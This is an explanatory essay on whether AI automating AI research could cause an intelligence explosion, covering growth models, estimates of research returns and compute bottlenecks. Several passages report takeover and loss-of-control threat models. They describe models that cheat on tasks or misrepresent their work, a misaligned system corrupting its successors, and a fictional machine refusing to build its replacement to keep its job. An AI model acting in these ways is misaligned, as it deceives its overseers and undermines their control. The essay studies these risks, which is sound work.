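# When would an intelligence explosion threaten humanity, and could the risks be managed in time?

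## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would make one dangerous?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that would happen if AI systems did AI research well enough for each advance to speed up the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. At ten times the present pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. The paper's 22 authors think an explosion is possible but call the evidence preliminary. They include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI systems).

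Others think the idea is badly founded. The philosopher David Thorstad takes aim at the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that this claim depends on implausible assumptions about growth. ("Singularity" is a later name for the explosion, though people use the word for several other things as well.)

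Whether an intelligence explosion would happen is a separate question from whether it would do harm, since faster progress could also bring medical cures years or decades sooner. Both questions go back to the same short argument.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good sketched the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report on early learning machines. He expected that people would one day use a capable enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

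The most widely cited version came six years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies the repetition, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

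Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it wants to keep its job. Good wrote that the machine could still acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself beyond recognition.

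Neither reply addresses the argument's weak point. The argument gives a reason to think that each machine can build a better one, but it doesn't show how much better the new machine will be or how long building it will take. Research tends to get harder once people have solved the easy problems. For an explosion to occur, each improvement must increase the designers' ability enough to keep ahead of this growing difficulty.

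Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a numerical example of how the argument can fail here. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than the one that built it, as Good's reasoning requires, but even if the halving continues forever, the total gain is only about 21%.

### Chalmers's version and its "defeaters"

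The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into explicit premises so that opponents could say which one they reject. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, or superintelligence, if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

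The move from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, but biological reproduction is not, even though it produces human-level intelligence. The move from AI+ to AI++ needs the step that Good left out, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

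His support for it is rather thin. He argues that fairly small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design, and compares Alan Turing, who gave the world the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing important. That is some reason to think ability matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how fast the problems get harder, which the halving series depends on. Economists have since recast the thesis as a quantity to measure, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

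Chalmers also qualifies every premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People might not want to build such systems, or might actively prevent it, and an AI system might decline to create a successor. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, so someone can accept the whole argument and still expect no explosion, because people choose not to have one.

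He also notes that the self-improving ability might be a narrow one, such as programming, and might grow enormously without bringing much skill at science, warfare or making peace. This is easy to miss when the ability is simply called "intelligence".

### How developers build an AI model, and where compute comes in

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would use artificial neural circuitry and would learn from reinforcement, somewhat as a child does. Developers set the weights through training, not by hand. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token, a fragment of text, over an enormous collection of writing, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction to reduce the error. In post-training, developers refine the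 model for particular kinds of work, for example by letting it attempt mathematics or coding problems and strengthening whatever led to answers that pass an automatic check. Recent gains come increasingly from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the human work around a training run into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. By "automating AI research", people mean handing both kinds of work to AI.

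All of this uses compute, meaning computing hardware and the calculations it performs. Training is the most conspicuous use. The largest runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 elementary operations, according to an International AI Safety Report estimate cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single run can last three months or more.

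Running a trained model also takes compute, so the number of chips a company has limits how many AI researchers it could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while frontier developers employ thousands. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day, and in one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. If the number of tokens per task is off by a factor of ten either way, the estimate could be as low as 2 million or as high as 200 million. It assumes AI systems that match human experts and take no more compute to run than today's, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the capacity that now serves customers.

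A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow AI research. Researchers usually test an idea on small models before risking an expensive run, and each test needs its own chips. If a company had 20 million AI researchers but could run only a few thousand experiments at a time, most of the researchers would have to wait to test their ideas.

### A loop that already runs in part

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Ord uses the term for everything from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where they do none, and he includes loops whose gains soon end. Anthropic uses it more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says "we are not there yet". Ord's broader usage is more convenient, and by that definition recursive self-improvement is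 already happening. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase.

Such a loop could produce an explosion, but it could also multiply the speed of progress by a fixed amount or raise it only briefly. Older technologies had similar loops, as when better chips run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the research it takes over. While people still do an essential part of the research, their pace limits the whole process. As AI systems replace them on more tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence that the loop exists but rather weak evidence that it will lead to an explosion, particularly since writing code is only one of the jobs involved.

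The gains can come from hardware or software. AI systems might help design better chips or automate the factories that make them, but manufacturing and construction would still take years. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the number of chips stays fixed and progress comes from better algorithms, data and code. A developer can use an improved model to help build the next one almost immediately, and if the improved model needs less computing power, the same chips can run more AI systems doing research. This is why most recent writing focuses on the software version. It would also be harder for outsiders to see, because companies use their newest systems internally first and would have no new factories to build. Hardware gains could later prolong an acceleration that software started.

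### Alignment, and the step Dietterich thought dangerous

Good had doubts about where this would lead. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued such a machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

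Researchers now call much of this problem alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Alignment is difficult because developers train the system instead of writing those aims into it line by line. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and a system can score well in ways nobody wanted. Today's models sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

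In a self-improvement loop, this kind of flaw could spread from one system to those it helps to build. Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in its present models could compound over generations until people lost control. Ord adds that a single misaligned system might deliberately corrupt every later one. Anthropic also thinks the opposite could happen: well-aligned models could discover better ways to align their successors, or be wise enough to stop.

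The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich put the danger somewhere quite specific. He objected to the picture of an explosion as a nuclear chain reaction that starts when someone piles up too much AI in one place. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argues that it could not happen by accident, because it requires a system to carry out four steps again and again:

1. It conducts experiments on the world. Pure reasoning can extend knowledge in mathematics and parts of physics, but almost everywhere else knowledge grows from evidence.
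2. From those experiments it discovers simplifying structure. For most interesting problems, as far as anyone knows, the cost of an exact solution grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so progress depends on finding regularities that allow a short cut.
3. It designs and implements new computing devices and algorithms that exploit the short cuts.
4. It grants these offspring autonomy and resources, so that they can go through all the steps themselves.

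Dietterich argued that the danger comes only from giving a system autonomy and resources. Until that happens, people keep control of a discovery and can study it before deciding what to do with it. He considered regulating research on automated algorithm design but judged that such rules would be hard to enforce. He proposed limiting the resources that a new system may use, which he called easy in practice because engineers do it every day when they test new devices.

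This works well against an accidental chain reaction. It is less convincing for a company in a race, which may know how to withhold computing power from its AI researchers but have strong commercial reasons to supply it. Dietterich also treats autonomy and resources together, though a company could grant one without the other. It could require human approval for every new model and still give each one a data centre. Research might then accelerate with very little machine autonomy, and the company's owners could become enormously powerful without any AI system escaping human control. In 2015 Dietterich knew of no system that had granted autonomy and resources to the systems it created. By 2026 Anthropic was describing agents that hand hours of work to other agents, which is at least a small part of what he had in mind.

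### Five conditions for catastrophe

For an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe by the route that most worries people, five things would have to be true.

1. AI systems can do most AI research, including whatever part of choosing and judging experiments would otherwise hold up the rest.
2. The loop overcomes its frictions. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and models need data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take time however clever the researchers are.
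3. The resulting systems, or the people who own them, gain overwhelming capability. Skill at AI research has to carry over into things like hacking, weapons or persuasion. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might far exceed people in mathematics and cyber operations long before it does so generally, and that physical experiments and supply chains would slow even a generally superhuman system.
4. The systems' aims, or the uses people make of them, are harmful, and the controls fail. Alignment covers only part of this, since a system that faithfully obeys a would-be dictator is aligned with its user.
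5. Society responds too late. A virus spreads by itself, for example, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

The conditions on this list are linked. If the loop overcomes its frictions and speeds up, there is less time to test controls and for governments to act, so the failures further down the list become more likely. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate a probability for each condition and multiply them as if they were independent.

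Several serious dangers require only some of the five. A terrorist who uses a capable model to design a pathogen needs safeguards to fail and public health to react slowly, but does not need AI progress to accelerate. People could also lose control of AI while it advanced at an ordinary pace, if they withdrew from AI research and so lost the chance, and eventually the expertise, to notice problems. A small group with a large enough lead could seize power using AI systems that do exactly as they are told. An explosion that produced only well-behaved systems, controlled by responsible people, could still put people out of work faster than governments could arrange help for them.

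## When would AI research done by AI keep speeding up?

In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a self-improving AI would improve faster than further improvements became harder to find. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to improve its own ability to make improvements would either level off or shoot upwards, which he called "foom", because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce steady growth. Hanson expected progress to come, as it had in the past, from many small innovations spread over many firms, so growth might speed up a lot without any one project leaving the others behind. The part of their dispute about speed depends on the step missing from Good's argument, which is whether research ability can keep ahead of the growing difficulty, and neither man had figures on this for AI research.

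Researchers have since tried to supply the figures with a growth model borrowed from economics. It is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. In the version that Chan and colleagues use for AI, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. If this year's algorithms need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same performance, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. E is effective research labour, the amount of research being done at a given moment, counted in human researchers or their equivalent.

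The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much a larger workforce speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software gets better, which economists call fishing out.

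Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling of software quality multiplies this rate by 2^(−β). If β is 1, the rate halves with each doubling, and a company can keep up the old pace only by hiring more people. Similarly, computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep the rate of progress steady.

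Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so E is proportional to A, or E = kA with k constant. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate k^λ × A^(λ−β). Doubling software quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). The growth rate therefore rises only if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, software quality grows exponentially. If r is below 1, software quality keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

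The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. For software to improve at a steady rate while the workforce grows, A^(−β) × E^λ has to stay constant, so each doubling of E must come with λ/β doublings of A. If r is 2, doubling research effort makes the software four times as good. Once AI does the research, this software supplies four times as much labour, which is more than enough for the next doubling. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes the software only 1.4 times as good, and the next doubling takes longer.

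### Are better researchers the same as more researchers?

The assumption that E rises in proportion to A holds exactly if all the progress is in inference efficiency, the amount of work a trained model does per unit of compute. If each AI researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, but a substantial part comes from software. They estimate that even at the present pace, efficiency gains would multiply an automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

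Training efficiency is harder to include in the model. When training takes less compute, a developer can use the same chips to produce a more capable system, which provides better researchers but not necessarily more. The model then has to specify how many extra researchers a given gain in quality is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in step with training efficiency, but say that this may be wrong.

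Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks the standard model goes wrong at this point because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill (2025) raise a similar objection in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remarking that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world.

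Ord says that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion" but doesn't model the intelligence explosion itself. He still considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could always work on increasing intelligence instead if that worked better. This seems right provided the systems are already as good as the best human researchers when the model starts. If they fall short in some way that adding more of them can't make up for, the model starts too early.

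### From 4.5 months to two weeks

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the equation in their supplement. They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which are averages over three subfields of AI and give an r of about 1.4. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone have been taking to double training efficiency. The second then takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6.

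Nine doublings take about 17 months (4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76)). By then the software is 512 times as good as at the start, and progress is a little more than ten times as fast.

The result depends heavily on the gap between λ and β. If the gap is zero, every doubling takes 4.5 months. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, the gap is −0.2 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
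|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% | about 2 weeks | about 17 months |
| 0 | 100% | 4.5 months | about 40 months |
| −0.2 | 115% | about 14 months | about 75 months |

A value of 1.40 for λ is rather odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, as though they never duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues averaged, describe exponents above 1 in earlier work of this kind as unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately with confidence, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable.

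But the speed also depends on λ. If r stays at about 1.4 and λ is lowered to 1, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. With λ at 0.5, it takes about 44 months. That would still be a remarkable acceleration, but people would have more than twice as long to notice it and react.

Another simplification, starting the calculation from today's pace, works in the opposite direction. The switch to full automation could itself cause a jump, since a company that employs thousands of researchers might suddenly have the equivalent of millions. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, so that r is only about 0.7 and progress must eventually slow. In the model, a workforce a thousand times larger would still immediately make progress about 32 times as fast, and software quality would have to double 25 times before the pace fell back to its starting level. An r below 1 therefore means that the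 acceleration won't sustain itself, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous burst.

It is unclear how far to believe in such a burst, because Jones's equation is least trustworthy when the workforce jumps. He built his model for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. It contains no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, so an unlimited workforce would produce unlimited progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

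### Where the estimates of r come from

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Good records of both are rare.

The best evidence comes from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho that used the history of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much stronger each improvement makes the program. The researchers converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, but too close to rule out a true value above it.

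The same study covered computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. For each of these, the researchers had only one average rate of improvement with which to update a deliberately vague initial guess about r, so their estimates were vague too. All four central estimates were above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI put more weight on the chess result because the data were much better. A well-known study of the whole US economy found an r of about 0.32, so returns in software look unusually high.

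Ho and Whitfill applied a similar method to vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals for vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1, while the interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1.

That should be the most relevant of the three, but a second estimate by Ho and Whitfill for the same technology makes it look much less solid. They measured research effort by the resources of one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025, rather than by counting papers. In logarithmic units (1.0 means multiplying by about 2.7), they put the growth of its spending on compute at about 1.3 a year and of its staff at about 0.85, and gave compute two-thirds of the weight. Research effort on this measure grew by about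 1.15 a year and software efficiency by about 1.1, so r is slightly below 1, on the other side of the threshold from the 1.9 obtained by counting papers.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is one of the more bullish readings. They compared how long software took to double in quality in several domains with how fast research inputs grew. In a comparison of published estimates, Tadepalli lists theirs as a range from 1 to 4, and a later one by Davidson and Tom Houlden as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

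Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, is the newest. Most earlier work on AI used training efficiency, but how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run depends on inference efficiency. Tadepalli therefore starts with how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen, excluding the part due to better hardware. Because that figure covers only a small set of models over a short period, he combines it with three estimates based on training. He finds that each year efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold and staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

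Tadepalli also drops the assumption of full automation. In his model, an intelligence explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and progress on one can't make up for a lack of the other. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He says this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose, and he thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise estimate. He also found that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

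How far r is above 1 also matters. At 1.07, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, software quality would have to double about 51 times before progress became ten times as fast. That would take more than seven years and make the software about two million billion times as efficient. Software improvement would very probably run into some limit first. An r of 1.07 meets the mathematical condition for acceleration, but an explosion that compresses years of progress into months needs either a considerably higher r or a large jump at the start.

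### Why the true value may be higher or lower

The estimates may be too high, mainly because compute was growing throughout the period they cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have been possible only because they had more chips. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they train with little. Such discoveries might become rarer if the stock of chips stopped growing. Epoch AI also notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, which would make sense if better hardware had been helping people find better algorithms.

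Ho and Whitfill tried a rough correction for this. If compute keeps its two-thirds weight in research and doesn't grow, the effective value of r falls to a third of the original estimate, which puts all their estimates below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) likewise hold that an explosion can happen only if research labour can readily substitute for compute.

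The estimates may also be too low. Most cover only pre-training, so they leave out improvements in post-training and in the software that lets an AI system use tools. More intelligent AI systems may also add more to research than the model accounts for. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, producing a genius is worth more than a proportional increase in the number of researchers.

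The OpenAI figures also leave out academic research. The company has used ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI. Counting that work would lower the measured growth of research effort and so raise the estimate of r.

Other flaws could push the answer either way. Paper counts are a poor measure of research on language models, because useful ideas also come from other fields. For instance, the residual connections commonly used in language models owe a lot to work on computer vision. But counting all the vision papers would have included a lot of irrelevant work. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software has improved at a constant rate, although the arrival of models trained to reason at length may have sped up progress.

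Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical work on the same records will add little, and propose experiments instead. A company could randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes and compare how many useful ideas each group finds. Researchers could also rerun old training methods on new data, and new methods on old data, to learn how much of the improvement came from the data. Ho and Whitfill don't expect these experiments to settle the matter, partly because few organisations can afford tests at the scale of the largest training runs.

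In a note on a joint paper about the economics of recursive self-improvement, researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describe the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in their model. They list several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, but find none of the evidence for them overwhelming and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This seems a fair reading, since the estimates fall on both sides of 1 and are too scattered to justify either predicting an explosion or dismissing one.

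### Why the length of the loop matters

In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the series never stopped, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under 19 months, so software quality would become infinite on a particular date. On a graph, the curve would approach a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

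The equation's prediction of infinite growth can't be literally true. Chan and colleagues say r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes the prediction. He compares the equation to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process very well even though the process later levels off. The equation might likewise fit the early part of an intelligence explosion, which might include an enormous rise in capability.

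Ord's main objection is that the equation leaves out the time it takes to go round the loop, because it assumes each improvement speeds up research the instant someone thinks of it. People or AI systems have to design the improvement, build it into a new system, test that system and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one loop the generation time, by analogy with the time between one infection and those it causes in an epidemic. In AI it can range from seconds, for a change to the instructions and tools around a model, to months for a new round of pre-training and decades for a new method of making chips.

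Suppose every trip takes three months. Only four fit into a year, and each improves the system by a finite amount, so after any number of years its capability is still finite, however large the gain from each trip. Capability can reach a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

The time per trip also has to shrink quickly. If the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time still grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years, and even a fixed gain per trip would be enough to produce an asymptote.

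Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would double the speed of the AI researchers and so halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. If instead no doubling could take less than three months, perhaps because somebody has to build the new machines, the first four doublings would still take 45 months, but each later one would take three months. Computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start by the end of the fourth year, and their speed would multiply by 16 every year after that. This growth would be extremely rapid, but it would be exponential, with no vertical asymptote.

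Ord identifies a class of growth between exponential growth and growth with a vertical asymptote, which earlier models of AI had mostly overlooked. Suppose some measure of capability rises by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. This is faster than exponential because the growth rate keeps rising, yet the curve never becomes vertical. Jones's equation excludes this class, since any r above 1 leads to an asymptote. More general equations allow it, but only within a narrow range. It becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth once the model includes a generation time that can't fall to zero.

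Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times, the time each round of improvement takes, can come arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter and the growth rate rises. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, and it eventually levels off as the systems approach some limit. Ord presents this sequence as plausible, not as a forecast, and it assumes that each round improves capability by a roughly constant proportion.

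Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, the quantity in Chan and colleagues' example, which depends on how much each trip around the loop achieves as well as how long it takes. A three-month trip that makes a system 64 times better gives an average doubling time of two weeks, so a short doubling time doesn't mean that each trip is short. Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for post-training on problems with checkable answers.

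Ord's analysis also limits what anyone can infer from a measured value of r. Whether growth has a vertical asymptote depends on the whole future relationship between capability and the speed of improvement. Without strong assumptions about that relationship, a few years of measurements can't confirm or rule out an asymptote. Ord still treats returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as limited evidence against one. He would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling, and at how much further the generation time could be cut.

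None of this is very reassuring about safety, because progress could be dangerously fast even if the curve had no vertical asymptote. In the example where monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year. Ord says that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed never rose again, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

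## What could stop or slow the acceleration?

The simple form of Jones's equation used so far includes only software quality and research labour. Real AI research also needs chips, data, time and, for now, people. If one of these stays scarce while AI labour becomes plentiful, it may slow progress. The size of the effect depends on how well extra labour can make up for the shortage.

### Experiments need chips

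Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If a company responds by using about 20% more compute per researcher, σ is about 2. If it uses only 5% more, σ is about 0.5. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

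Imagine a lab in which compute and labour start with equal weight in the standard formula for research effort. It then gains a huge number of AI researchers but no more chips. Its research effort would multiply as follows:

| σ | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any σ below 1 imposes a ceiling, but a company could still speed up a great deal before reaching it. If compute starts with half the weight, the ceiling is 16 times the starting effort when σ is 0.8, but only twice when σ is 0.5. If compute starts with a tenth of the weight, the ceiling at a σ of 0.5 is ten times the starting effort.

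In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out how σ changes the condition for explosive growth when the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and r must be greater than 1. If σ is 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, which is how Ho and Whitfill's rough correction cut r to a third. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

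The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with estimates of the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. The estimate of σ is based on how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

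They estimated σ in two ways. The baseline version assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful for research whatever the size of the largest models, and gives a σ of 2.58. The "frontier experiments" version instead measures how many experiments near the size of the largest training run a company has enough compute to run. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations therefore imply that compute and labour are either strong substitutes or almost perfect complements, depending on the version.

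The answers differ because compute became far cheaper while the largest training runs became far bigger. Companies bought so much of the cheaper compute that its share of their spending rose, which is what we would expect if compute can substitute for researchers. But the cost of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. If research needs such experiments, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because researchers couldn't replace it.

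Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different later estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, because a constant drops out of the calculation, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed. The frontier version is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that each company always had enough compute for the same number of frontier experiments.

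The baseline result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, if only by about one standard error.

More years of the same data would probably not settle this. The important question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training run. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have already predicted the performance of large models from very small ones. AI researchers might learn to do this better. If a company can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest, the compute for one full-sized run is enough for a thousand experiments. But if that ratio stays fixed, each experiment still has to grow along with the largest run. To remove the bottleneck,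 AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs to large ones.

More efficient algorithms don't automatically solve the problem, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest run in the same proportion. Some also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. The example shows how estimates of r from a period of growing compute could be too high.

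### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a research project takes ten months and AI can do nine months of the work instantly. The project still takes a month, so it goes only ten times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that can't speed up limits how much faster the whole process can become. Thorstad uses the same reasoning to argue against the intelligence explosion.

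Economists call a similar pattern the Baumol effect. When some tasks become much more productive and others don't, the slow tasks account for a growing share of the total cost and eventually limit overall progress. In AI research, the slow task might be deciding which problem is worth a large experiment, or something that requires learning on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, but he has long argued that present models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity.

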